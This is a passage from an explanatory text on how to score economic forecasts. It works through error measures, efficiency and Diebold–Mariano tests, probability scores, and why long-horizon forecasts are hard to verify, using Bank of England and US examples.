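For the model this is 4.7 ÷ 8 = 0.59. The root mean squared error squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root:

RMSE = √[(e(1)² + … + e(T)²) ÷ T]

The model's squared errors total 5.35, so its RMSE is √0.67 = 0.82. The no-change forecast's squared errors total 8.95, which gives an RMSE of 1.06.

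Squaring gives large misses more weight. Year 5 accounts for 43% of the model's total absolute error but 75% of its total squared error, so the RMSE mostly measures the model's error in that year. This extra weight is appropriate if one error of 2 points does more harm than four errors of half a point.

The choice of measure also affects what a forecaster should publish. The probability-weighted average of the possible outcomes minimises the expected squared error, and the median minimises the expected absolute error. The forecaster in the previous section, who saw a 70% chance of 2% inflation and a 30% chance of 5%, should publish 2.9% if the scorer uses RMSE and 2% if the scorer uses MAE. Scoring is therefore fair only if forecasters know the measure in advance.

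Both measures treat forecasts that are too high and too low alike, but a central bank may not. In *Forecasting for monetary policy*, Coroneo (2025) therefore also scores the Bank of England's forecasts with an asymmetric loss function, exp(αe) − αe − 1, where e is the outcome minus the forecast. With α = 0.5, the loss is 0.72 when the outcome is 2 points above the forecast and 0.37 when it is 2 points below. A forecaster who fears the first error about twice as much as the second will deliberately forecast high, and will look biased to anyone who scores the record with squared errors.

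### Bias and efficiency

The model's mean error of +0.19 has a standard error of 0.30, so it could easily be chance. Without year 5, it would be −0.07. Large biases in opposite directions can also cancel, leaving a long record with a small average bias. *Learning from forecast errors* (Abiry, Hurley and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to the Bank of England's forecast evaluation, finds that the Bank's wage forecasts one and two years ahead were significantly too high before the pandemic and significantly too low after it.

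A forecast can be unbiased and still use information badly. The usual check is a regression that Jacob Mincer and Victor Zarnowitz proposed in 1969, which fits a straight line to pairs of forecasts and outcomes:

outcome = α + β × forecast + u

Here u is what the line leaves unexplained. If α is 0 and β is 1, adding a constant to the forecasts or rescaling them would not have improved them. A β below 1 means the forecasts varied too much, so that high ones tended to be too high and low ones too low.

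The fitted line for the model is 0.52 + 0.88 × forecast, which is close to the ideal. The line for the no-change forecast is 1.53 + 0.48 × forecast. The no-change forecast has almost no bias, with a mean error of +0.04, but it is inefficient. After a year of 5% inflation it predicts another 5%, and the fitted line suggests 3.9% would have been better.

Neither result is conclusive with eight observations. The standard error of the model's slope is 0.43, so the data are compatible with any slope from zero to about 2. A joint test that α = 0 and β = 1 gives a p-value of 0.82 for the model and 0.38 for the no-change forecast. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this far from the ideal if the forecasts were efficient.

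With more data, the test can detect real faults. The Bank of England's one-year-ahead forecasts of GDP growth had an average error of only 0.08 points over the decade to 2025, excluding the pandemic. Abiry and colleagues still reject the hypothesis that α = 0 and β = 1, with a p-value below 0.01. They suspect that frequent revisions to GDP partly explain the result, since most of their comparison models fail the same test.

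Another efficiency test uses forecast revisions. If forecasters take in news promptly, this quarter's revision should be unpredictable from earlier ones. Revisions to the Bank's unemployment forecasts fail this test, which suggests that its forecasters took in news gradually. A stricter standard is that nothing known at the time of a forecast should predict its error. No one can test everything that was known, but Abiry and colleagues test some likely predictors. They find, for example, that when the Bank forecast stronger growth, inflation up to nine quarters ahead tended to be higher than forecast. That result is more useful to a modeller than an overall score, because it points to a particular relationship in the model that may be too weak.

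A forecaster can pass these tests and still be inaccurate. If inflation varied at random around 2.9%, a forecaster who published 2.9% every year would be unbiased and efficient, but would never warn of a year with unusually high or low inflation.

### Choosing a benchmark

An RMSE of 0.82 might be excellent or poor, depending on how hard inflation was to forecast. The Bank of England reports that the RMSE of its one-year-ahead inflation forecasts rose from 0.6 points in 2015–19 to 3.7 points in 2022–25. The energy shock also increased the errors of outside forecasters and statistical models, so the sixfold rise does not by itself show that the Bank became six times worse at forecasting. Dividing one forecaster's RMSE by another's for the same years removes much of the effect of a difficult period.

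The next table compares the model with four possible benchmarks. The AR forecast is 0.8 + 0.6 × last year's inflation, as in the first section. The target is a constant 2%. The consensus is the average of an invented panel of forecasters, who predicted 2.1, 2.1, 2.1, 2.5, 3.2, 4.2, 3.0 and 2.3.

| Forecast | Mean error | MAE | RMSE | Model's RMSE ÷ this RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | +0.19 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
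| Consensus | +0.20 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 1.16 |
| AR equation | +0.38 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| No change | +0.04 | 0.89 | 1.06 | 0.77 |
| Constant 2% | +0.89 | 0.94 | 1.36 | 0.60 |

A promoter and a critic of the same model could both report its record truthfully, the promoter saying that its errors were 40% smaller than the benchmark's and the critic that they were 16% larger.

The no-change forecast is a natural benchmark for a variable that wanders without returning to a particular level, such as an exchange rate, but a weak one for a variable that returns to normal after a shock. In years 6 and 7, it kept predicting high inflation while inflation fell, and any forecaster who expected a partial return to 2% would have beaten it. The AR equation already includes that tendency to return, so if a structural model beats the no-change forecast but not the AR equation, its record is evidence only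 that inflation tends to come back down.

A constant forecast at the target is hard to beat in calm times. Over the first three years its RMSE was 0.26 and the model's was 0.33, so anyone scoring the record then would have preferred the constant. In years 5 and 6 the constant was very inaccurate. It is a useful check on whether a central bank's long-horizon forecasts contain anything more than the assumption that policy will work.

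The consensus is usually the hardest benchmark to beat, because individual forecasters' errors partly cancel in the average. The Bank quotes Ben Bernanke, who reviewed its forecasting in 2024, as saying that individual forecasters have had "great difficulty systematically beating the consensus". A model that loses to the consensus may still be useful. The panel's members may use similar models, read the model's published forecasts and add judgement, so the comparison tests whether the model adds to what they already know, which is a higher standard than having some skill.

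US data show how much the benchmark matters. *ForeComp* (Shin and Schor, 2026) recalculates results for the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a long-running panel whose median forecast serves as a consensus. From 1985 to 2007, the panel's RMSE for output growth four quarters ahead was 26% lower than that of a no-change forecast. It was only 2% and 5% lower than those of two versions of an autoregression, and neither difference was statistically significant. For the current quarter, the panel's RMSE was 19% lower than those of the autoregressions, as one might expect given that forecasters read monthly data and the news.

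The forecaster and the benchmark should also have the same information. Abiry and colleagues ran a vector autoregression two ways. When the model forecast every variable, its RMSE for current-quarter inflation was 5.6 times the Bank's. When staff gave it the Bank's conditioning paths, the two RMSEs were equal, presumably because those paths already included the Bank's near-term forecast. The first comparison mostly measures the value of up-to-date data, and the second can't measure skill at that horizon.

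### The Diebold–Mariano test

Over eight years, the model's RMSE was 23% lower than that of a no-change forecast, but one of the two was bound to have the lower one even if neither was better. In 1995, Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published a test of whether such a gap is larger than chance would explain.

For each year, subtract the benchmark's squared error from the model's:

d(t) = e_model(t)² − e_benchmark(t)²

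A negative d(t) means the model did better that year. The differences for the eight years are 0.00, 0.00, −0.20, −1.20, +0.39, −0.84, −1.60 and −0.15, and they average −3.60 ÷ 8 = −0.45.

If the two forecasts are equally accurate in the long run, the expected value of d(t) is zero. The average of T independent differences, each with variance s², has variance s² ÷ T, and with many observations it follows a normal distribution approximately. So if the forecasts are equally accurate, the ratio

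DM = average of d ÷ √(s² ÷ T)

behaves roughly like a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Only 5% of such draws lie beyond ±1.96.

The squared deviations of the eight differences from their average add up to 3.30, so the estimate of s² is 3.30 ÷ 8 = 0.41. The standard error of the average is √(0.41 ÷ 8) = 0.227, and DM = −0.45 ÷ 0.227 = −1.98. The p-value from the normal table is just under 5%, so the model's advantage is "significant".

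Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, calls the test "almost embarrassingly" simple. It can be used without knowing where the forecasts came from, so it works equally well for a model, a survey or a person. Diebold insists that it compares forecasts, not models. It assumes only that the differences have a stable mean, variance and pattern of correlation over time. The forecast errors don't need to be so stable. In year 5 the model missed by 2.0 points and the no-change forecast by 1.9, so the difference in squared errors is only 0.39, even though that year's shock dominates both records.

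### The correction for small samples

The normal table is too generous here, because it treats the spread of the differences as known. Eight numbers give only a rough estimate of the spread, and dividing by 8 after measuring deviations from the sample's own average makes the estimate too small. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1997), in *Testing the equality of prediction mean squared errors*, proposed a correction that has become standard. It multiplies the statistic by

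√[(T + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1) ÷ T) ÷ T]

where h is the horizon in periods, and compares the result with Student's t distribution with T − 1 degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails than the normal.

With T = 8 and h = 1, the factor is √(7 ÷ 8) = 0.935, and the statistic shrinks from −1.98 to −1.85. The critical value rises from 1.96 to 2.36, and the p-value is about 11%, so the model's advantage is no longer significant. For one-step forecasts, the corrected test is the ordinary t-test from introductory statistics.

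The same test gives −1.43 against the AR equation and −1.64 against the constant 2%. The model beat the constant by much more than it beat the no-change forecast, but the evidence for the larger lead is weaker because nearly all of that lead comes from years 5 and 6. The statistic against the panel's consensus is +1.92, so the record doesn't establish that the model is worse either.

None of this shows that the model and the benchmarks are equally good. If the differences kept the same average and spread, and were roughly normal, it would take about 20 years of forecasts to have an 80% chance of a significant result against the no-change forecast. Even long records can be uninformative. *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM* (2026) compared two sets of neural networks with a no-change forecast of the S&P 500 share index over 966 trading days. The no-change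 forecast had slightly smaller errors, but neither difference was significant (the test statistics were 1.35 and 1.15). The paper rightly attributes this to the test's lack of power and does not conclude that the networks were as accurate as the no-change forecast.

The correction also does not solve every problem of small samples. When the differences in one quarter resemble those in the next, 40 quarters contain less information than 40 independent observations. Shin and Schor compare the professional panel's forecasts of current-quarter growth with a forecast of no change over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original test statistic is 2.79 and the corrected one is 2.76, both significant. Four other tests, designed for this kind of dependence in short records, give statistics between 1.83 and 2.26, and none rejects equal accuracy at the 5% level. Shin and Schor recommend trusting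 these four tests when the two groups disagree. Coroneo uses one of these methods for the Bank of England, and with 20 quarters it raises the 5% critical value from 1.96 to 2.57.

Forecasts made several periods ahead have overlapping errors, which a later section explains, so the variance formula needs extra terms. In very short records, the formula can produce a negative variance, which makes the test impossible to calculate. In simulations, Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse (2017), in *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples*, found that this happened more than 40% of the time with eight forecasts made six periods ahead.

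### Squared or absolute errors

The test works with any measure of loss, and the choice of measure can change the result. With absolute errors, the eight differences between the model and the no-change forecast are 0.0, 0.0, −0.2, −0.6, +0.1, −0.6, −0.8 and −0.3. Their average is −0.30, and the corrected statistic is −2.54, beyond the critical value of 2.36. The model therefore beats the no-change forecast significantly on absolute errors but not on squared errors. A scorer who tries both measures and reports whichever gives a significant result has a more than 5% chance of finding skill where none exists.

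The choice of loss function also matters for real forecasts. Coroneo evaluated the Bank of England's inflation forecasts from 2019 to 2023 and found that they significantly outperformed a no-change forecast at every horizon when she used absolute errors, but that the results depended heavily on this choice.

Absolute errors are less sensitive than squared errors to extreme years, which can badly distort the test. Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen (2026), in *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing*, study cases where the differences in error between forecasts have infinite variance, so rare, enormous values keep the estimated variance from settling down. A test with a nominal error rate of 5% can then reject a true hypothesis of equal accuracy up to 70% of the time, and more data don't help. Squaring makes infinite variance more likely, because squared errors can have it even when the errors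 themselves do not. In an application to exchange-rate risk in emerging markets, the standard test favoured one sophisticated model over all nine rivals, but a test that allows for heavy tails could not show that the simple methods were less accurate.

Squared errors have an advantage when statisticians measure the outcome imperfectly. Suppose the published figure is the true outcome plus a measurement error w. The difference in squared errors becomes

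d(t) + 2w × (benchmark forecast − model forecast)

If w averages zero and nobody could have predicted it when the forecasts were made, the extra term also averages zero, so the noise makes the comparison less precise but doesn't favour either forecaster. Hoga and Dimitriadis (2021), in *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error*, prove that this does not hold for absolute errors, and warn that published comparisons of growth forecasts by absolute error need "extreme caution". Squared errors are therefore safer for GDP, but absolute errors are a reasonable choice for UK consumer price inflation, which is not revised after publication.

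### Nested models, many models and changing skill

The test needs further changes when one forecast's model is nested in the other's, meaning that it is a special case of the larger model. For example, if an economist estimates a and b in the AR equation, setting a = 0 and b = 1 gives the no-change forecast.

Suppose that changes in inflation really are unpredictable. Let c be the actual change next year and g the change that the larger model forecasts. The larger model's squared error is

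(c − g)² = c² − 2cg + g²

while that of no change is c². Because c is unpredictable, cg averages zero, so the larger model's squared error is greater on average by g². It is estimating coefficients whose true values the smaller model already assumes, and every mistake in the estimates adds noise to its forecasts. Clark and West (2004), in *Using Out-of-Sample Mean Squared Prediction Errors to Test the Martingale Difference Hypothesis*, demonstrate this and propose a test that allows for it. A larger model that merely ties with no change has therefore done better than a useless model would be expected to do, and the tie is weak evidence that it has found something.

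Clark and West's test is about whether inflation is predictable at all, which may not matter to someone who has to choose a forecast. The extra variables could have real but small effects, and the noise from estimating those effects could cancel the benefit of including them. Clark and McCracken (2009) developed a test for this case, in which the larger model is closer to the truth but no more accurate in a sample of the size available. Their test is about whether an economist with limited data can exploit the predictability, so the two tests can give different results without contradicting each other.

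Trying many models raises the chance of a lucky success. With ten independent comparisons, keeping the overall error rate at 5% requires a critical value of about 2.8, even in a large sample, instead of the 1.96 used for a single comparison. Competing models usually resemble one another, however, so treating them as independent is too strict. The econometrician Halbert White's "reality check" of 2000 uses simulation to estimate how large the best model's lead over the benchmark would be by luck alone, given how closely the models' records move together. Peter Hansen later refined it and, with colleagues, developed the model confidence set, which keeps every model that cannot be ruled out as the best using the data. All of these methods require a full list of the models the researcher tried, including the ones that failed.

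A model's skill may also change over time, which a single average conceals. All of the model's advantage over the no-change forecast comes from years 4, 6 and 7, and it did slightly worse in the year when inflation jumped to 5%. Raffaella Giacomini and Barbara Rossi's 2010 fluctuation test repeats the comparison over a moving window, such as 16 quarters, and looks for any window with a significant difference. Because testing many windows raises the chance of a false alarm, it uses a higher critical value than a single test. Abiry and colleagues used it to date the change in the Bank's wage forecasts. A short window contains few forecasts, so the test finds large, sustained changes in skill but misses brief ones.

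### Scoring the stated uncertainty

The scores so far use only the central forecast. The stated margin of error is also part of the claim and needs its own score.

Suppose the model's forecaster says that the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard error of 0.3 points. The 90% range is then the forecast plus or minus 1.645 × 0.3 = 0.49 points. The simplest check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside the range. Five of the eight outcomes did, or 63%. If the ranges were right, the probability of three or more misses in eight years would be about 4%. The worst miss is stronger evidence against them. In year 5 inflation was 2 points above the forecast, or 6.7 of the stated standard errors. Under the normal distribution, a miss at least that large has a probability of roughly 1 in 38 billion.

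After the first three years, 0.3 would have looked sensible even to a careful forecaster, because the model's RMSE was 0.33 and all three outcomes had fallen inside the 90% range. Anyone who bases a range on errors from a calm period takes the same risk. A forecaster who set ranges for one-year-ahead inflation using the Bank of England's 2015–19 RMSE of 0.6 would have faced typical errors six times as large after the pandemic.

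Coverage is also easy to manipulate. A forecaster can achieve exactly 90% coverage without telling the public anything useful, by publishing a range from −50% to +50% in nine years out of ten and a range that is certain to be wrong in the tenth.

The probability integral transform uses more of the forecast. For each year, it is the probability the forecast gave to outcomes at or below the one that occurred. If the stated probabilities are right, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 over a long record. For the model with a standard error of 0.3, they are 0.37, 0.91, 0.09, 0.99, 1.00, 0.09, 0.02 and 0.37. Six of the eight lie in the top or bottom tenth. If the stated probabilities were right, between one and two would fall there on average, and six or more would do so about 1 time in 800. Values that pile up at both ends show that the ranges are too narrow, values that cluster in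 the middle show that they are too wide, and values mostly near 1 show that the forecasts are too low.

Besides achieving an even spread, a good probability forecast is sharp, meaning that its ranges are as narrow as the evidence allows. Someone who always published the long-run distribution of inflation would achieve an even spread, but the forecast wouldn't be useful because it would predict nothing about a particular year.

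### One score for accuracy and honesty

Two common scores reward both qualities together. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, and higher is better. For a normal distribution with standard error s and forecast error e, it is

log score = −0.92 − ln(s) − e² ÷ (2s²)

In year 1 the model's error was −0.1. With s = 0.3, its score is −0.92 + 1.20 − 0.06 = 0.23. In year 5 the error was 2.0, and the score is −0.92 + 1.20 − 22.22 = −21.94.

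The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) compares the forecast's cumulative curve with that of a perfect forecast. The forecast's curve shows the probability that inflation will be at or below each possible rate. The perfect forecast's curve jumps from 0 to 1 exactly at the actual rate. The CRPS is the area under the squared gap between the two curves, so lower is better. It is measured in percentage points of inflation and equals the absolute error when the forecast is a single number.

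Both scores are "proper", which means forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The table uses them to score the model's forecasts with their narrow ranges, the same central forecasts with a standard error of 0.8, and a no-change forecast with a standard error of 1.0.

| Forecast | Standard error | Outcomes inside 90% range | Average log score | Average CRPS |
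|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model, narrow ranges | 0.3 | 5 of 8 | −3.43 | 0.47 |
| Model, wider ranges | 0.8 | 7 of 8 | −1.22 | 0.44 |
| No change | 1.0 | 7 of 8 | −1.48 | 0.61 |

The overconfident model has an RMSE 23% lower than the no-change forecast but a far worse log score. Its log score is better in six of the eight years, because narrow ranges score well when the central forecast is close, but its losses in years 4 and 5 outweigh those gains. Anyone who used the model's ranges to decide how much to insure against high inflation would have done badly, even though its central forecasts were better. The wider ranges correct this without changing the central forecasts, although in practice a forecaster would have had to choose 0.8 without knowing the RMSE for all eight years.

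The narrow model still scores better than no change on the CRPS, because the CRPS penalty grows roughly in proportion to the size of a miss, whereas the log score's penalty grows with the square of the ratio of the miss to the stated standard error. The log score is the better choice when the danger is that a forecaster will dismiss extreme events as impossible, but a single year can determine the result. The corrected Diebold–Mariano statistic for the log scores of the narrow model and no change is only −0.8, because almost the whole gap comes from year 5. The coverage and transform checks give much clearer evidence of overconfidence here.

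Forecast ranges are hardest to compare when misses are rare. A typical score adds a range's width to a penalty for each miss, so the narrower range scores better on every forecast until the first miss. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) shows that this run of small advantages can make the Diebold–Mariano test overstate the evidence for the narrower range. In a simulation with 250 forecasts and only a handful of misses, the test still favoured the narrower range in 12% of samples.

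For years, the Bank of England showed the uncertainty in its forecasts with fan charts, which surround the central forecast with shaded bands of decreasing probability. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) finds that the bands matched outcomes relatively well for inflation but less well for GDP growth. It also finds that statistical models of the whole range of outcomes did better in some respects, especially for extreme events.

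Bernanke's review judged the conceptual foundations of the fan charts "weak" and recommended replacing them with scenarios, such as a path for inflation if energy prices rise sharply. Coroneo objects that the two serve different purposes, because a scenario explores one risk while a probability forecast covers all of them. Scenarios also make it harder to hold the forecaster to account. Unless the Bank attaches a probability to each scenario, no outcome can count against the set, and none of the scores above apply.

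## Why long horizons are hard to forecast and hard to check

The eight forecasts in the previous section were each for one year ahead. Ten-year forecasts are less accurate, because more can happen in ten years than in one. Their results also arrive far more slowly, so even a skilled forecaster may never collect enough of them to prove that skill. If a record of ten-year forecasts shows no skill, the forecaster may have none, or the record may be too short to show it.

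### How fast predictability fades

Let y(t) be the distance of some variable, such as inflation, from its long-run average in year t, and suppose that an AR model describes it exactly:

y(t) = b × y(t−1) + u(t)

The surprises u(t) average zero and are independent of one another. Substituting the equation into itself gives the value h years ahead:

y(t+h) = b^h × y(t) + [u(t+h) + b × u(t+h−1) + … + b^(h−1) × u(t+1)]

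The forecaster knows y(t) but none of the surprises in the brackets, so the best forecast is b^h × y(t). The bracketed sum is the forecast error. If y has variance V, the forecast has variance b^(2h) × V. The future surprises are unrelated to y(t), so the error accounts for the rest of V, and the predictable share of the variance is b^(2h). The table shows the case b = 0.8.

| Horizon | Predictable share of variance | RMSE ÷ RMSE of predicting the average | How often the forecast beats the average |
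|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 64% | 0.60 | 69% |
| 2 years | 41% | 0.77 | 63% |
| 5 years | 11% | 0.94 | 55% |
| 10 years | 1% | 0.99 | 52% |

The last column shows how often the forecast is closer to the outcome than the average is, assuming normally distributed surprises. At ten years, a forecaster who knows the true equation and its exact coefficient does barely better than someone who always predicts the average. With the coefficient of 0.6 from the first section's inflation equation, predictability fades faster, from 36% at one year to 13% at two and under 1% at five.

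A more sophisticated method can't avoid this unless it uses other information. *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction* (2026) sets out the most any method can gain in expected score over always publishing the variable's long-run distribution. This limit equals the "mutual information" between the outcome and the forecaster's data, a measure of how much the data reduce uncertainty about the outcome. For the AR model with normal surprises and the logarithmic score, it is −½ × ln(1 − b^(2h)), which is 0.51 at one year and 0.006 at ten. The same limit applies to a neural network trained on the same past values. New information, such as news that the government will increase a sales tax in two years, can raise the limit.

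### Levels, growth rates and changing trends

Output has no fixed average to return to. Suppose it grows each year by a constant trend plus an independent shock with a standard deviation s of 2%, so that a bad year lowers its path permanently. After h years the shocks have built up a variance of h × s². The forecaster also has to estimate the trend. The average growth rate over the past n years misses the true trend with a variance of s² ÷ n, and the mistake recurs every year, so after h years it contributes h² × s² ÷ n. Adding the two parts gives

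error variance = s² × h × (1 + h ÷ n)

With 50 years of past data, the standard error of the forecast is √(4 × 1 × 1.02) = 2.0% at one year, √(4 × 10 × 1.2) = 6.9% at ten and √(4 × 30 × 1.6) = 13.9% at thirty. Error in the estimated trend accounts for about 2% of the variance at one year, a sixth at ten and three eighths at thirty.

These are errors in the level of output. Dividing them by h gives the standard error of average annual growth, which falls from 2.0 percentage points at one year to 0.7 at ten and 0.5 at thirty. A longer horizon therefore makes the same forecast look more accurate when it is scored on average growth, even though the error in the level increases.

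The formula also assumes that the trend never changes. If trend growth drops by 1 percentage point just after the forecast, output will be about 10% lower than forecast after ten years and 30% lower after thirty. These shortfalls are 1.4 and 2.2 times the standard errors above. Projections of UK productivity from data ending in 2007 went wrong in a similar way.

A model can allow for such shifts by letting the trend change by a random amount each year. If those changes have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, they add 0.2² × (1² + 2² + … + h²) to the variance.

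| Horizon | Standard error from shocks alone | With an estimated trend | With a trend that also shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 years | 6.3% | 6.9% | 8.0% |
| 30 years | 11.0% | 13.9% | 23.9% |

The figures in the last column are still too low, because a moving trend is harder to estimate than a fixed one. The 0.2 is also a guess. When yearly shocks are 2%, it is very hard to tell from fifty years of data whether the trend shifts by 0.2 points a year or stays fixed, yet assuming that it shifts adds 10 points to the standard error at thirty years.

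### How far ahead published forecasts are informative

Breitung and Knüppel (2018) developed two tests in *How far can we forecast?* to find the horizon at which real forecasts lose their value, using only the forecasts and the outcomes. They call a forecast uninformative if its mean squared error is at least as large as the variance of the outcome, since a user could then do as well by assuming the average. One test compares these two numbers, using a version of the Diebold–Mariano statistic adapted to nested models. The other checks whether high forecasts tend to go with high outcomes. Each test starts with the current quarter and lengthens the horizon one quarter at a time until it no longer detects any information.

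They applied the tests to the average forecasts from Consensus Economics, a survey of professional forecasters, for the G7 countries and the euro area, mostly between 1996 and 2016. Forecasts of quarterly GDP growth were informative up to a median of one and a half quarters ahead on the first test and two on the second. For annual inflation, the median was three quarters on both tests.

Inflation looks more predictable than growth here only because of how statisticians define it. Annual inflation is roughly the sum of four quarterly price rises, and some of those have already happened when the forecaster starts work. Someone who knows last quarter's price rise and assumes average rises for the next three quarters will predict annual inflation two quarters ahead better than the long-run average does, without any forecasting skill. In *The trouble with predictions* (2018), a shorter account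 of the same work, Breitung and Knüppel infer that forecasts of quarterly inflation may be informative only for the current quarter.

The forecasters seem to have known this. Their 2016 forecasts of US inflation settled at about 2.3% at the longer horizons, close to the 2.27% average over the period studied. When all long-horizon forecasts are close to the average, little distinguishes one forecaster from another. The Bank of England's forecasts lose their advantage over simple benchmarks by the second year, as the next section reports.

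The tests can miss real information. In one simulation, Breitung and Knüppel generated data from an AR model whose forecasts were informative in principle at every horizon they tested. With 50 or 100 forecasts, the tests detected this at most 3% of the time and usually found information only one period ahead, partly because small errors in the estimated coefficient were enough to cancel the small gain from using it. The results for real forecasts are therefore better read as the horizon up to which skill can be demonstrated, and some skill may remain beyond it.

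The first version of the tests was also a little harsh, because it compared forecasters with the average of the period they were forecasting, which nobody knew at the time. The published version (2021) adds a comparison with the average that a forecaster could have calculated when making the forecast. It still finds the forecasts "barely informative beyond two to four quarters ahead".

Outside information can make forecasts informative further ahead. Japan's government announced its large sales-tax rises well in advance, and when Breitung and Knüppel included the periods around them, forecasts of Japanese inflation were informative at least six quarters ahead.

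*On the Limits of Prediction* (2026) criticises stopping a test at the first horizon where forecasts are uninformative. Its example is a monthly series with a strong yearly pattern, which is predictable one to four months ahead and again at eleven to thirteen, but not in between. A test that stopped at month five would miss the later predictable months. However, predictability can return like this only when the forecaster uses limited information, such as the latest month alone. Someone with the full history can use the same month of the previous year to forecast at any horizon up to a year, and for a series with a stable average, the best forecast never gets more accurate as the horizon lengthens. Professional forecasters use all the data they can get, so the stopping rule is reasonable for them.

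### Six decades, six results

A ten-year forecast takes ten years to check. If a forecaster makes one at the start of each decade, sixty years of data are enough to check six forecasts.

The simplest test counts how often the forecaster came closer to the outcome than a benchmark did. If the two are equally good, each wins with probability one half, and the chance that either wins all six comparisons is 2 × (½)^6, or 3%. The chance that either wins at least five is 22%, so a test at the 5% level requires six wins out of six. A forecaster who truly wins 70% of the time will achieve this with probability 0.7^6, or 12%, which means the test misses such a forecaster about seven times out of eight.

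An 80% chance of detecting the same forecaster's edge requires about 47 windows, or 470 years. Even a 70% win rate is a generous assumption, since it is roughly what the AR forecaster in the first table achieves one year ahead. Ten years ahead, that forecaster wins 52% of the time, and detecting such a small edge by counting wins would take more than 6,000 windows.

The Diebold–Mariano test uses the size of each win, so it can work with fewer results. In the previous section's example, about 20 annual forecasts would have given an 80% chance of a significant result against a no-change forecast. A lead of the same relative size at a ten-year horizon would take two centuries to establish.

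### Overlapping forecasts

Starting a new ten-year forecast every year adds little information, even though it gives 51 windows in sixty years instead of six. Windows that start a year apart share nine of their ten years, so a single deep recession can spoil ten forecasts in a row. For the drifting output above, with a known trend, errors from windows that start k years apart have a correlation of 1 − k ÷ 10, and the correlation between their squared errors is the square of that. Adding up these correlations shows that the average of the 51 squared errors is about as precise as an average of eight independent ones, only two more than the six separate windows provide.

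For this reason the Diebold–Mariano test needs extra terms at longer horizons. If γ(k) is the covariance between the differences in squared error k periods apart, then

variance of the average difference ≈ [γ(0) + 2γ(1) + … + 2γ(h−1)] ÷ T

The terms stop at h−1 because the best possible forecasts made h or more periods apart have no surprises in common. A scorer who leaves out these terms treats 51 overlapping windows as 51 independent results. If the differences are correlated like the squared errors above, the test will find a statistically significant difference between two equally good forecasters more than 40% of the time.

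Even the extra terms may not be enough when one of the forecasts makes persistent errors, as a constant forecast of 2% does whenever inflation stays away from 2% for years. In *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, Coroneo and Iacone (2024) simulated comparisons over 50 periods in which one forecast ignored a variable, and they varied that variable's persistence. When the variable had no persistence, one version of the test detected a real difference in accuracy 73% of the time. When the variable followed an AR model with a coefficient of 0.8, detection fell to 6%, about the rate expected from chance. At 0.95, the test detected a difference in 29% of samples, but it also reported one in 32% of samples in which the forecasts were equally accurate.

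They found the same problem in euro-area inflation forecasts for 2010 to 2020. One quarter ahead, a constant 2% forecast had a mean squared error more than ten times that of an AR model. Yet the difference was not significant at the 5% level in two versions of the test that are among the least prone to false positives. Inflation was below 2% for most of the decade, so the constant forecast's large errors came in long runs and amounted to only a few independent observations. It may therefore be harder to show that a good forecast beats a bad benchmark than to show that it beats a decent one.

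Coroneo and Iacone recommend checking how persistent the differences in error are before trusting the test. The tests for short, dependent records mentioned in the previous section also reduce false positives but do not eliminate them. Newer methods make no assumptions about dependence, but some require a known limit on the size of the differences, and inflation forecast errors have no such limit. No method can get sixty years' worth of independent evidence from ten-year forecasts, and the record is often not enough to tell which forecaster was better.

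### Ranges for the next 10 to 75 years

Pension funds and governments need long-run forecasts anyway. The US Congressional Budget Office (CBO), for example, forecasts growth 75 years ahead to judge whether Social Security can cover its costs. A range is more useful than a single figure for such purposes, and *Measuring Uncertainty about Long-Run Predictions* (Müller and Watson, 2016) develops a way to calculate one for average growth or inflation over periods of up to 75 years.

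They reduced each series to its average and twelve slow waves, the shortest of which lasts about eleven years, because quarterly ups and downs carry little information about the next half-century. The right width for the range then depends mainly on how long shocks persist, and a single country's history contains only weak evidence about that. They therefore calculated a Bayesian range, by averaging over many possible degrees of persistence, and a "robust" range, wide enough to have the stated coverage at every degree they considered. The table gives some of their 67% ranges for the United States, from data for 1947 to 2014.

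| Average annual rate, % | Next 10 years | Next 25 years | Next 75 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP per head, Bayesian | 1.1 to 3.0 | 1.3 to 2.6 | 1.5 to 2.4 |
| GDP per head, robust | 1.1 to 3.0 | 1.2 to 2.6 | 0.5 to 2.4 |
| Consumer price inflation, Bayesian | 0.4 to 4.5 | 0.3 to 4.8 | 0.1 to 5.3 |

The Bayesian range for growth narrows as the horizon lengthens, as in the formula for average growth above, while the range for inflation widens because inflation has no comparably stable average. Even within the narrow growth range of 1.5% to 2.4% a year, income per head could multiply by anywhere from roughly three to six over 75 years. Growth at the lower end of the robust range would multiply it by only about one and a half.

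The first ten years of these forecasts are now over. US consumer prices rose by about 3% a year between 2014 and 2024, and GDP per head by a little under 2%, so both outcomes fell inside their 67% ranges. One result per variable is too few to check whether such ranges contain the outcome two times in three, as they should.

Müller and Watson considered macroeconomic data too short for a proper check, so they tested the method on daily financial data, using 260 days to forecast the average of the next 130. This gave them 115 separate windows for the interest rate on short-term US government debt. The 67% Bayesian range contained the outcome 53% of the time and the robust range 65%. A simpler range, which assumed that shocks fade quickly, contained it 11% of the time. The test is good evidence that ignoring persistence makes forecast ranges unreliable, but weaker evidence about the next 75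 years of economic growth, which may not behave like a scaled-up version of daily interest rates.

Ranges can also be too wide. In 1946, applying the simpler method to the turbulent data since 1901 would have given a 67% range of 0.1% to 3.7% for average growth per head over the next 46 years. Actual growth was 2.1%. With the much lower post-war volatility, the range would have been 1.3% to 2.4%. Müller and Watson point out that the wide range was arguably more plausible in 1946, when many forecasters expected a return to the conditions of the 1930s.

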